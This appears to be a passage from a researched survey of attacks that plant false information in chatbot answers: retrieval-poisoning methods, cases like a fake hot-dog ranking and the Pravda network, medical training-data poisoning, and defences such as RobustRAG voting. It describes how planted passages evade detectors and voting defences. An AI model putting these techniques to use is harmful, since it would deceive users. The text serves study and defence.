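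Zhang and colleagues then built an attack called CorruptRAG, which had success rates of 85% to 97% with one planted passage. The passage states the correct answer but describes it as outdated, so the genuine passages that give this answer look outdated too. This makes the attack much harder to counter with correct passages. When the researchers added more of them to the context, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 69% to 14%, while CorruptRAG's fell only from 97% to about 80%.

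*One Shot Dominance* (2025) introduced another single-passage attack, AuthChain. Its passage covers every part of the question and attributes the false answer to a respected institution, with a recent date. In tests on the full collections, averaged over six models including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, it succeeded 87.0% of the time on HotpotQA, 81.5% on MS MARCO and 77.8% on Natural Questions. Rewording the questions barely changed the results. Earlier conversation on the same subject weakened the attack more. After three rounds, the success rate for GPT-3.5 on HotpotQA fell from 90% to 61%, perhaps because the conversation already contained evidence for the right answer.

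### Tests published in 2026

Newer experiments confirm that one passage can be enough, but also give reasons to doubt that the highest success rates would carry over to real systems. In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a passage with an invented story about why the accepted answer changed. The attack succeeded 61% to 91% of the time against four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and did at least as well as the older attacks in every comparison.

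However, the search was much easier than in the PoisonedRAG experiments. For Natural Questions, the collection held at most 127 genuine passages and 100 planted ones, so nearly half the passages were false. The rate was lowest on MS MARCO, which had 9,139 genuine passages. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what small models do with a false passage than of how often a search program would find one among millions.

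In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) compared five single-passage attacks on eight models from four vendors. Their own attack names the correct answer and explicitly denies it. It was the most successful on Mistral 7B for all three question sets, but other attacks worked better on some other models. Their attack weakened most when they removed the denial from the passage. Each of the five defences they tested lowered the success rate, but some attacks still worked. A developer who tests a chatbot against PoisonedRAG alone could therefore underestimate the risk.

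*Confundo* (2026) points out that real systems rarely store documents word for word. They clean the text and cut it into pieces, which can separate the part that matches the question from the false claim. Many earlier tests used documents too short to be cut. In *Confundo*'s experiments, even slight rephrasing could halve an attack's effect. However, the paper's own attack is designed to survive this processing, so the processing is not a reliable defence.

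### When a model accepts a passage over what it learned

The planted passage often contradicts a correct answer the model learned in training. Following a retrieved passage over training can still be the right choice, since a model that always trusted its training would give outdated information, such as last year's prices. In the PoisonedRAG experiments, the model was also instructed to answer from the passages it received, so the attack's high success rates partly reflect the model following its developer's instructions.

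*One Shot Dominance* tested how much a passage's presentation matters. It used 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer correctly without documents, mixed false documents with correct ones, and measured how often the models gave the false answer. Some false documents only replaced the right answer with a wrong one, while others also cited an authority.

| Share of correct documents | GPT-3.5, plain falsehood | GPT-3.5, with authority | GPT-4o, plain falsehood | GPT-4o, with authority |
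|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37.6% | 71.7% | 17.9% | 55.5% |
| 67% | 14.5% | 52.1% | 7.6% | 43.5% |
| 75% | 7.6% | 47.0% | 2.5% | 46.1% |

GPT-4o resisted plain falsehoods well, especially when most documents agreed with what it had learned. But when the false documents cited an authority, the rate at which it accepted the falsehood rose from 2.5% to 46.1%, even though three quarters of the documents were correct. A recent date and an official source are good reasons to update a belief if they are genuine, but the model could not check whether they were.

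Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues (2025) studied the same question without documents in *Injecting Falsehoods*. Their attacker intercepts the user's question, for example through a malicious browser extension, and adds text to it before it reaches the model. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly from its training. The added text was a command to answer wrongly, a false statement about the subject, or an unrelated fact from another question. On average, the command produced a wrong answer 55.3% of the time, the false statement 42.9% and the unrelated fact 26.3%. The table shows five of the seven models, averaged over three question sets.

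| Model | Wrong after a command | Wrong after a false statement | Wrong after an unrelated fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.8% | 17.2% | 17.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.3% | 30.3% | 17.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.5% | 23.7% | 33.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 45.0% | 50.5% | 21.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 50.3% | 69.6% | 30.3% |

The last column helps interpret the one before it. GPT-4o made as many mistakes after an unrelated fact as after a false one, so there is little sign that it accepted the false statements. Phi-3.5-mini made more than twice as many mistakes after a false fact as after an unrelated one, so it probably did accept many of them. Some mistakes might have happened with no added text, because the researchers selected the questions with the models set to give their most probable answer but ran the attacks at the usual settings, which allow more variation.

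GPT-4o mini obeyed the command most often but was fairly resistant to false statements. Phi-3.5-mini showed the opposite pattern, so resistance to one attack evidently does not guarantee resistance to the other.

A model may also repeat a falsehood even when it retains the correct fact. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested Minerva-7B on 25 facts, each presented in five ways. The model made 18 errors when the question took a falsehood for granted, and between one and four in the other four versions. A question of the first kind would ask why the Garden's exits are locked, rather than whether they are. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) similarly found that models doing routine tasks often fail to correct a premise they can recognize as false. A user who has read a false report may therefore get a worse answer than one who asks a neutral question.

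Some defences try to make better use of what the model learned in training. AstuteRAG has the model compare the fetched passages with that knowledge before answering. In the *One Shot Dominance* tests, this reduced AuthChain's average success rate to about 41% on HotpotQA and 29% on each of the other two sets, less than half the rate without the defence. But the method needs a model that learned about the subject in training, so it wouldn't help with a question such as whether the Garden's exits worked last month.

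### Why a detector of commands finds nothing

Zhang and colleagues tested a detector that uses a language model to look for planted commands. It caught 95% of them and reduced their success rate to 6%. But it caught only 10% of the CorruptRAG passages, a lower rate than the 20% of harmless text it wrongly flagged, so a flag was no evidence of this attack. The two versions of CorruptRAG still succeeded 94% and 92% of the time. Warning the model to keep to its original instructions reduced the success rate of planted commands from 78% to 63% and made almost no difference to CorruptRAG.

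A better detector of the same kind would not catch the false report about the Garden's exits, because the report contains no command. If inspectors had found the exits locked, their report could contain exactly the same sentences, so no detector that uses only the passage can flag the false report and pass the true one. It would need information about who wrote the report, or other evidence to compare it with. Defences such as RobustRAG make this comparison by combining answers from separate groups of passages.

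False passages are also hard to detect by their style. *One Shot Dominance* measured perplexity, which is lower for more natural text, and found an average of 381 for HijackRAG, an attack that uses commands, compared with 70 for PoisonedRAG and 33 for AuthChain. AuthChain succeeded most often and was also the hardest to notice by its wording.

Fastowski and colleagues looked for signs in the model's answer instead. A model that obeys a command to answer wrongly tends to be unsure which wrong answer to give, but a false statement supplies one. They measured this uncertainty by the entropy of the model's word choices, which is higher when the model gives several words about the same probability. On one question set, Mistral Nemo's entropy rose from 0.28 to 0.75 after a command, but only to 0.33 after a false statement. Phi-3.5-mini's entropy fell slightly after a false statement, from 0.21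 to 0.19.

Classifiers trained on such measurements could still recognise a particular attack fairly well. Those trained only on false statements or only on unrelated facts reached an average AUROC of nearly 0.9. But the unattacked examples were all correct answers, so the classifiers may partly have learned to recognise wrong answers. A general classifier for all three attacks averaged only 0.59, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

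## False claims on the open web, in search answers and in training data

Many chatbots search the open web before they answer, so an attacker who wants to deceive the public doesn't need access to a company's document collection. In February 2026, the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain published an invented claim on a personal website. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI services were repeating it.

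### An invented hot dog champion

Lily Ray, a consultant on search rankings, had told Germain that a single blog post could change chatbots' answers. Germain tested this with an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" and ranked himself first. He explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that the list also included real reporters, who had given permission, and some fictional ones. In the article, he claimed to have eaten 7.5 hot dogs at a South Dakota contest that does not exist. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, the trick took about 20 minutes.

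Google's Gemini app and its AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results, copied the claim almost word for word. ChatGPT repeated it too, but Anthropic's Claude did not. Gizmodo suggests that Claude was either more discerning or slower to pick up the page, and a single test can't show which.

Google and OpenAI told Germain that they already knew about the problem and were working on it. Gizmodo later found that Google's summary no longer named any journalist, and that ChatGPT, when pressed, dismissed the story as coming from a single misleading or humorous source. These corrections may have covered little more than the published example. Germain had also invented traffic police officers famous for hula-hooping. When the host of Scientific American's podcast searched for them during the interview, Google's AI Overview described them as real.

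### Questions that few pages answer

Nobody had written about hot-dog-eating technology journalists before, so Germain's page was the only source on the topic. A Google spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that AI Overviews are "based on what sources on the web say about a topic", so an overview will probably be false if its only source is false.

Researchers use the term "data void" for a topic that reliable sources have written little about. Germain's counterexample is a question about Plato's main ideas, which countless pages answer in much the same way. An attacker would have to get a false page ranked above many established ones, and the model would still have learned the right answer in training. Germain advises more caution with product recommendations, breaking news and local businesses. The same caution applies to whether the Garden Hotel's emergency exits work, because hardly anyone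 except an inspector would write about them.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to take the title with an article about a later contest in Paris, but the chatbot kept naming Germain. By then, his BBC report and several blog posts had repeated the original claim. Germain thinks this coverage was the main reason her attempt failed, even though the BBC report said the claim was untrue. If he is right, a correction can make a false claim easier to find.

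### The Pravda network and two very different results

The Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that spread pro-Kremlin stories, published some 3.6 million articles in 2024. Sadeghi and Blachez (March 2025) argued in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the network was aimed at chatbots more than at human readers. They work for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who had told Russian officials that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI".

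NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories from the Pravda network. According to The Decoder, the chatbots repeated the falsehood in 33.5% of answers, debunked it in 48.2% and were inconclusive in 18.2%. UNITED24 Media reports that all ten repeated some of the disinformation and seven cited Pravda articles as sources.

A few weeks later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reported much lower rates in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, using four copies of each chatbot in Britain and four in Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers cited a Pravda site to support a false claim.

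Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of questions. All of NewsGuard's questions were about stories the network had spread, whereas Alyukov and colleagues included three broad claims that major news organisations had already debunked, such as the claim that NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. Each question produced 32 answers, and the citations divide as follows.

| Kind of question | Questions | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
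|---|---|---|---|
| Broad, widely debunked claims | 3 | 96 | 0 (0%) |
| Claims from NewsGuard's report | 5 | 160 | 14 (8.8%) |
| Very specific claims from Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

The studies also worded their questions differently. Alyukov and colleagues asked only yes-or-no questions. NewsGuard used innocent questions, leading questions that assumed the story was true, and malign ones that asked for help spreading it. In *Talking points* (October 2025), Maristany de las Casas measured the effect of such wording by asking four chatbots questions in five languages about the war in Ukraine. The chatbots cited sources linked to the Russian state in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased ones and 24% of answers to questions that demanded material for a fixed opinion. Across all 300 answers, only two links led to the Pravda network.

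The questions may not explain the whole gap, because NewsGuard also tested more chatbots, and developers had some weeks to react to its report before the second test. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for withholding its full list of questions and its scoring rules, which makes the higher figure hard to check. They also say NewsGuard confused repeating a claim with flagging it as false, but NewsGuard's separate figure for debunked stories suggests it did try to distinguish them.

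Neither percentage estimates how often ordinary users receive Russian propaganda, because few people ask about topics like secret laboratories in Armenia. The tests are better evidence of which questions are vulnerable, and their results largely agree on that.

### Whether the network caused the false answers

Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) describes the network's articles as part of the chatbots' training data. Publishing falsehoods for this purpose is often called "LLM grooming". Alyukov and colleagues reject grooming as the main explanation for their results. If it had worked, they argue, chatbots would have cited Pravda sites in answers to all kinds of questions, but almost all the citations appeared in answers to niche ones. They conclude that the chatbots used poor sources because good ones were missing.

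This argument is stronger against grooming through training than against planted pages in general. A data void and an attacker can both contribute to a false answer, as in Germain's experiment. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target such gaps, but they doubt that Pravda does, because it translates pro-Kremlin stories in bulk whether or not other media have covered them. A user who asks about one of those stories may get the same false answer whether or not Pravda targeted the gap.

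In their data, Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported false claims, yet it never cited a Pravda site. It may have found the claims elsewhere on the web, learned them in training, or made a mistake. An audit of only questions and answers can't reliably distinguish these causes.

### Later audits

NewsGuard has repeated its audits with new stories. In its *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), chatbots failed to counter Pravda's claims 24% of the time, including refusals to answer. In NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), the share of false answers on news topics rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025.

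The trend is less clear than that title suggests. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) found that chatbots repeated false claims 20% of the time in July, so the same comparison one month earlier would have shown almost no change. The January 2026 figure in NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) was just over 28%, but it was based on only ten false claims, so one hard story can move the average considerably.

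In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. Half the questions were neutral and half assumed that the story was true. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time and failed outright less often than search engines did. A search counted as an outright failure if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood uncritically.

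The AI summaries above search results did worse than both. Google's summaries debunked the stories most of the time, while Microsoft's Bing summaries mostly failed to. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context. The questions that NPR sent to Microsoft no longer produce a summary, which removes those errors but does not address similar questions.

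NPR also cites a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, in which AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. This fits the data-void explanation. Similarly, state-aligned sites appeared more often among Claude's sources when it failed to debunk a story. RobustRAG and similar defences weigh sources against each other, so they need some of those sources to be reliable.

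### False medical claims in training data

Developers also collect web pages to train new models, so a false claim on a page can influence a model before anyone asks it a question. The claim can reach the training data indirectly, through other sites that cite the page. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had cited Pravda sites as sources, and Wikipedia is among the most widely used training texts.

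In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated such an attack on The Pile, a public collection of training text. They replaced 0.001% of the tokens with medical misinformation written by a language model. Models trained on the altered text were more likely to make harmful medical errors. Carew, a physician who summarised the paper, puts the increase in inaccurate answers at about 5% (P = 0.038). If the false text had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear by chance in about 4% of such experiments. This is moderate evidence of a modest effect, from a single collection of text.

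A real attacker could not edit The Pile directly. NYU Langone, the medical centre where the research took place, says an attacker could instead put false articles on websites shortly before a known web crawl, in code that browsers do not display. One of its examples is a fake study claiming that surgeons can safely open a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on the standard medical benchmarks. These benchmarks consist mostly of exam questions from across medicine, whereas the attack changed the training data on a few topics. If 1% of a benchmark's questions concern a poisoned topic, and the error rate on those questions rises by five percentage points, the total score falls by only 0.05 points, too little to notice. The same problem arose with PoisonedRAG, where the system answered questions outside the attacker's list normally. Benchmarks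 can also miss harm because choosing the right option in an exam is different from writing advice for a patient.

Alber and colleagues therefore checked the models' answers instead. Their software compared medical statements in each answer with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful content caught (recall, R) with the share of flagged content that really was harmful (precision, P), was 85.7%. The formula is

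F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

so a recall of 0.919 and an F1 of 0.857 imply a precision of about 0.80. Roughly one flag in five was a false alarm. That may be acceptable if a doctor reviews the flagged answers. The method also works only for facts that the database records.

### A false belief in the context and in the weights

In the notation LLM(I, D), Germain's page changed the data D for one answer, whereas poisoned training text changes the function LLM by altering the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

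| | False belief in the context | False belief in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | As long as the system keeps fetching the text | Until the developer retrains, edits or replaces the model |
| Cost to plant | One page may be enough, and it can work within a day | Usually many pages, published before the developer collects its data |
| Removal | Delete the text or stop fetching it | Deleting the page has no effect on a trained model |

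It is hard to estimate how much text an attacker would have to publish to plant a belief in a model's weights. For a model trained on a trillion tokens, 0.001% of the training data is 10 million tokens, or 10,000 pages of 1,000 tokens each. The Pravda network publishes far more than that. But its articles cover many subjects, and developers filter their training text and remove duplicates, so an attacker can't know how much of the published text will end up in a model's training data.

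Poisoning a larger model may not require proportionally more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that nearly the same number of documents affected models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the largest models trained on 20 times as much clean text. It studied backdoors, however, which cause bad behaviour only when a chosen trigger appears. The result may not apply to false facts, because clean text may contradict a false fact many times but rarely contains a backdoor's trigger.

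An attacker with access to a model's weights can insert false claims without planting them in the training data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, a 2024 paper, describes inserting false medical facts by changing 1.1% of a model's weights, which left its performance on other medical tasks intact. Someone could do this to an open-weight model and offer the altered copy for download.

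Labelling false text as false may not prevent a model from learning it. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers trained models on invented documents that supported a false fact. Adding a warning to the top of every document weakened the model's belief only when the fact was egregiously false. By contrast, NPR reports that fact-checking articles in the training data may greatly improve a model's answers. One possible reason is that a fact-check gives the correct account, whereas a false document with a warning still contains only the false one.

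Developers may be able to find some planted beliefs by inspecting the model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) trained models on false facts, such as that Kansas voters had approved an abortion ban they actually rejected, and found traces of the subject in the models' internal activity. The traces were weaker when the researchers used fewer documents or mixed in unrelated text. A poisoned web crawl would contain a huge amount of unrelated text, so this method would probably work less well on a model trained on one.

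Beliefs from training and beliefs from context can also reinforce or correct each other. GPT-4o's knowledge helped it resist plain falsehoods in retrieved passages, but it would not have protected the model if the training text had contained the same falsehoods. A correct page in the context can sometimes override a false belief in the weights, but retrieval was of limited help with the poisoned medical models.

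### Promotion and attack

Many companies now pay for generative engine optimization (GEO), the successor to search engine optimization, to influence AI answers. GEO includes writing clear product descriptions that a search program can easily find, and publishing lists in which a company ranks itself above its competitors. Germain told Scientific American about a study in which ChatGPT cited such a list in about 44% of cases when asked for the best product of some kind.

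An AI answer can cite a company's page without recommending the company. *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 83% of AI answers that used a self-ranking page did not mention the company behind it. In those cases, the list may even have helped the company's competitors.

Other cases could harm people. Gizmodo describes AI answers that falsely called a brand of cannabis gummies "free from side effects", and others that took recommendations for hair transplant clinics and gold investments from the companies' own press releases. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) cites a June 2026 report by 404 Media that companies also use Reddit to manipulate ChatGPT and Google's AI search.

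Two questions help distinguish an attack from ordinary promotion: is the claim false, and would readers trust it less if they knew who wrote it? The intention to influence an AI system doesn't distinguish them, because nearly all marketing now has that intention. If the Harbour Hotel accurately describes its quiet rooms on its own website, it is promoting itself. If its owner praises the same rooms under a guest's name, the claim may be true, but the review is deceptive because guests and assistants treat it as independent evidence. The false fire report about the Garden is an attack regardless of who signs it.

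A list of the city's best hotels that puts the Harbour first lies in between. People who find it through ordinary search can see that it is on the Harbour's website and allow for bias. An AI assistant may turn it into an unqualified recommendation, with the source behind a link that few people open. The Harbour has done nothing new, but the assistant has removed the information that made the list harmless. The answer therefore has to include a disclosure too, for example that the ranking comes from the hotel. *Position* (2026), a paper on the governance of GEO, also calls for a focus on disclosure.

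*Google’s AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google's spam policy has explicitly covered attempts to manipulate AI answers since May 2026, although Google says that this only clarifies existing rules. According to ForkLog, sites that break the rules can lose their place in the rankings or disappear from the results. The rules apply to both hidden instructions and what Google calls inauthentic mentions of a brand, so they cover planted commands as well as planted facts.

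Enforcing them is harder for facts than for hidden instructions, which are visible in a page's code. A paid comment praising a hotel can look exactly like a satisfied guest's. PPC Land notes that Google's signals for detecting planted mentions are less established than those for unnatural links. *GEOHunter* (2026) instead maps a whole network of GEO sites, which may reveal coordination that no single page shows. Schwartz (2026) reports in *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam* that Google's John Mueller said in October that the company's systems would eventually catch up with the low-effort tactics people now use to rank well in AI search.

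## RobustRAG, answering from a vote among sources

A chatbot that can't tell a genuine passage from a planted one can still limit how much any single passage affects its answer. In an ordinary RAG system, a false passage like those in PoisonedRAG can influence how the model reads the others. RobustRAG avoids this by having the model answer from each retrieved passage separately and then combining the answers. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) presented it in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* as the first defence with a proven bound on the effect of planted passages.

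### The voting bound

Suppose a guest asks whether the Garden Hotel's emergency exits work, and the search program returns ten passages. RobustRAG asks the model the question ten times, each time with a different passage. If a passage doesn't help, the model should reply "I don't know", and RobustRAG ignores that reply. Say eight passages lead to "yes", one to "no" and one to "I don't know".

Let n₁ be the number of votes for the leading answer and n₂ the number for the runner-up. An attacker who replaces k passages does the most damage by turning k votes for the leader into votes for the runner-up. The totals become n₁ − k and n₂ + k, so the leader still wins if

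n₁ − n₂ > 2k.

In the example, the margin is 8 − 1 = 7. After three replacements "yes" still wins 5 to 4, but after four it loses 4 to 5. The attacker's wording makes no difference, because the model reads each passage separately and even a very persuasive one gets only one vote.

Most attackers can add pages but can't rewrite other people's. An added passage pushes out the lowest-ranked one, which may not be the one the attacker would choose. Xiang and colleagues therefore count only the votes of the passages that remain, and the leader is safe if its margin among them exceeds k. If the "no" and the "I don't know" ranked lowest, four added passages would push out both, along with two "yes" votes, and "yes" would still win 6 to 4.

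### Combining answers in different words

A simple count works for multiple-choice questions. For open-ended questions, it would treat "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" as different answers. Xiang and colleagues propose two ways to avoid this problem.

In the first method, software extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and drops the rare ones. The model then answers from the remaining keywords, without the passages. Suppose a keyword must appear in at least three answers, and the attacker controls one passage. The software keeps any word that appears in three or more honest answers and drops any word that appears in fewer than two, whatever the attacker writes. The attacker can only determine whether it keeps words that appear in exactly two honest answers.

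In the second method, as the model writes, it calculates the probability of every possible next word (strictly, token) for each passage, and software adds up the probabilities across passages. Since no probability exceeds 1, a planted passage can add at most 1 to any word's total. If "open" has a total of 6.2 and "locked" has 1.5, one planted passage cannot put "locked" ahead. In long answers, when the top two totals are too close, RobustRAG uses the word that the model would choose without any documents. Unlike the keyword method, which works with any model, this method requires access to the model's probabilities.

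### What the certificate means

To certify a test question, Xiang and colleagues work out which sets of keywords, or which sequences of words, an attacker who controls k passages could force. They generate the resulting answers and certify the question only if every answer is correct. If the possibilities are too many to check, the question normally counts as a failure. The table gives results for Llama 2 7B with ten passages, one of them planted. RobustRAG used a simple vote for the multiple-choice questions and keywords for the others.

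| Questions | Correct without RobustRAG, no attack | Correct with RobustRAG, no attack | Certified correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current affairs, multiple choice | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| Current affairs, short answers | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| Natural Questions, short answers | 57% | 56% | 31% |

The last figure means the system answers 31 of 100 test questions correctly whatever the attacker writes in the planted passage, even if the attacker knows the whole defence. The certificate applies to test questions for which the researchers had the right answers and the unattacked search results. A user can't use it to check whether a particular answer is safe.

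In actual attacks, RobustRAG did better than its guarantee. Planted facts succeeded on 76% of the short-answer current-affairs questions without a defence and on 11% with the keyword method. No attack in the paper succeeded more than 15% of the time against RobustRAG. The models tested were small or are now old, but the voting bound doesn't depend on the model. Answers took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long with the defence.

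The guarantee weakens as the attacker controls more passages. When three of the ten passages were planted, certified accuracy on the multiple-choice questions was still above 50%. With five planted, certified accuracy on the short-answer questions necessarily fell to zero, because genuine passages could no longer outnumber planted ones.

### Looking for contradictions

Reducing ten answers to keywords loses information, and the loss matters most when the answers are long. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the separate answers to decide which documents the model should read. A second model compares every pair of answers and marks those that contradict each other. Software then finds the largest group of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, preferring higher-ranked documents if two groups are the same size. The first model reads that group together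 and writes the final answer.

When GPT-4o-mini wrote short biographies, this method scored 80.1 out of 100, RobustRAG scored 61.2, and a system without a defence scored 81.0. With a planted command in the top-ranked document, this method scored 77.9, RobustRAG 60.4, and the undefended system 65.6. Shen and colleagues report similar trends for planted facts.

The paper also proves that if the attacker controls at most a fifth of the documents and the contradiction checker makes few enough mistakes, the chance that the chosen group contains a planted document falls exponentially as the number of documents grows. A perfect checker would exclude all planted documents as long as they made up less than half of the total.

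An attacker who knows about the checker can try to write a document that doesn't contradict the others. If the right answer is A, a checker rarely flags "A or B" as a contradiction. In a test with Mistral 7B and 50 documents, a top-ranked planted document using this trick entered the chosen group for 72.4% of questions, up from 61.4% for an ordinary attack. Accuracy did not fall, because the model usually chose A when other documents supported it. That is encouraging, but Shen and colleagues designed this attack themselves, and an outsider might find a better one.

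Trusting search rank is also risky. In the test, a planted document in 50th place entered the group for only 0.8% of questions, but people who plant pages try to make them rank high, as the makers of the fake software documentation did.

### Weighting sources by their record

Another approach gives more reliable sources more weight in the vote. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, estimate reliability without human fact-checkers. Their system queries every source with a set of test questions, takes a vote on each question, and scores each source by how often it agrees with the winning answer. It then gives a source with score w a weight of Nw − 1, where N is the number of sources, and repeats the voting and scoring until the scores settle.

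In one example, the question was when season 8 of the television series *Shameless* would return. Of six sources, two gave November 2018, one gave November 2017, and three gave no answer. A plain vote picks 2018, which is wrong. But the two sources for 2018 had scores of 0.26 and 0.32, and the source for 2017 had a score of 0.89. With N = 6, the weights are 0.56 + 0.92 = 1.48 for 2018 and 4.34 for 2017, so the weighted vote picks the correct answer, 2017.

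The estimates can be quite accurate for public claims that many news sites cover. For one politician, the system estimated that 17.5% of statements were true, while professional fact-checkers found 16.5%. Hwang and colleagues warn that the method is hard to apply to specialised topics, where few sources can confirm each other, and that someone could hack a reliable account.

Every source also starts with the same weight, and the system treats the winning answers as true, so a group of cooperating sites that won most of the test questions would receive the best scores. An attacker could instead earn a good score by publishing accurate hotel information for a year before lying about the Garden.

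### When planted passages win the vote

All these guarantees assume a limit on the number of planted passages among those the model reads. An attacker can exceed that limit with very few pages, as the PoisonedRAG experiments showed. In *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, Li, Guo and Xu (2026) planted three passages in a test where the model read five retrieved passages. In 52.9% of cases, all three were among the five, giving the attacker a majority.

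The table shows their results on Natural Questions with a 7-billion-parameter model. The attack success figures cover only cases where the search program retrieved at least one planted passage.

| Defence | Correct answers, no attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8% | 57.6% |
| RobustRAG or ReliabilityRAG | 21.6% | 51.2% |
| TrustRAG, clustering stage only | 29.9% | 31.3% |
| CoordGuard, cautious setting | 31.5% | 33.1% |
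| CoordGuard, strict setting | 19.2% | 16.7% |

RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG share a row because both use the same vote on short answers in this set-up. The attack succeeded against them 22.8% of the time with one planted passage among the five, 51.9% with two and 59.1% with three. The test was fairly easy for the attacker, since the planted passages competed with only 50 others. When Li and colleagues put them in the full collection, the planted passages formed a majority in 19.9% of cases, and the attack succeeded against RobustRAG 41.7% of the time.

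CoordGuard, Li and colleagues' own defence, treats close agreement as a warning sign and removes groups of passages that closely resemble both each other and the question. The strict setting does this whenever such a group exists, which loses many correct answers because genuine passages about the same fact also resemble each other. The cautious setting acts only on unusually tight groups. When attackers chose passages that looked less coordinated, attack success against the strict setting rose from 18.0% to only 21.9%, although they did not optimise against the complete system. CoordGuard detects coordination without checking whether passages are true, and it is weakest against a single planted passage, which forms no group.

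In other tests, voting also failed more often as planted passages accumulated. *ShieldRAG* (2026) tested a mix of attacks. On one question set, their success rate against RobustRAG rose from 22% with one planted document to 84% with five. The rate rose only from 12% to 21% against TrustRAG, which filters groups of similar passages and also uses what the model learned in training. But Zhurekbay and colleagues found that each of their five single-passage attacks succeeded against TrustRAG at least 60% of the time on HotpotQA with GPT-4o-mini.

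How a test counts successful attacks can change which defence looks best. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, planted one passage for each of 100 HotpotQA questions. The attacker's answer appeared in 60 responses both with and without TrustRAG, but many of the TrustRAG responses mentioned it in order to question or reject it. A language model judged that 35 responses endorsed the false answer without TrustRAG and 11 did with it.

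*PRA-RAG* and *RAGSentinel*, two defences from 2026, offer new guarantees but still need most of the retrieved passages to be uncorrupted. *PRA-RAG*'s default setup makes a fifth of the passages false, rounded down, so one of eight. *RAGSentinel* reports low attack success even when attackers know the whole defence, but its guarantee assumes that most passages are uncorrupted.

### Many documents from one author

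In the voting bound, k is the number of passages, not the number of people who wrote them. The owner of the Harbour Hotel could set up six websites that all say the Garden's exits are locked, and would win the vote by 6 to 4 if the other four passages say the exits work. If the system recognised the six sites as one source, the owner would lose by 4 to 1.

Removing duplicate passages only catches attackers who don't reword their copies. Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, gave a model six planted passages along with two that supported the right answer and two others. When the six were near-identical copies, a filter that compared their words caught every set, and even without the filter the model gave the false answer only 4.0% of the time. When the six made the same claim in different words, the filter caught none and the rate rose to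 22.8%. A filter that compared meanings caught 85.8% of the reworded sets and wrongly flagged 1.8% of honest pairs on the same topic, while a stricter setting caught 98.6% of the sets but wrongly flagged 12.1% of the pairs.

Honest publishers also repeat each other. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) examined 200,000 news articles and found that at least 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet, mostly through news agencies, shared ownership or syndication. A false agency report can therefore collect many votes without anyone coordinating them. The researchers also invented claims about fictional people and asked models to judge them. The small model phi4 accepted 21% of the false claims after one report and 90% after three identical reports from different outlets. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate rose from 64% to 76%, but the increase was not statistically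 significant.

When told that the three reports were reprints of one story, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the false claims, but phi4 still accepted 82%. Using software to show the model only one report from each chain of copies was more reliable. In a test with real news articles, this cut the share of false claims that phi4 accepted from 57–67% to 9% for copies and 14% for reworded versions. For reworded versions with invented details, the rate was still 34%. Metales and colleagues found no solution for separate outlets that agree on a lie without copying each other, which the Harbour's owner could arrange.

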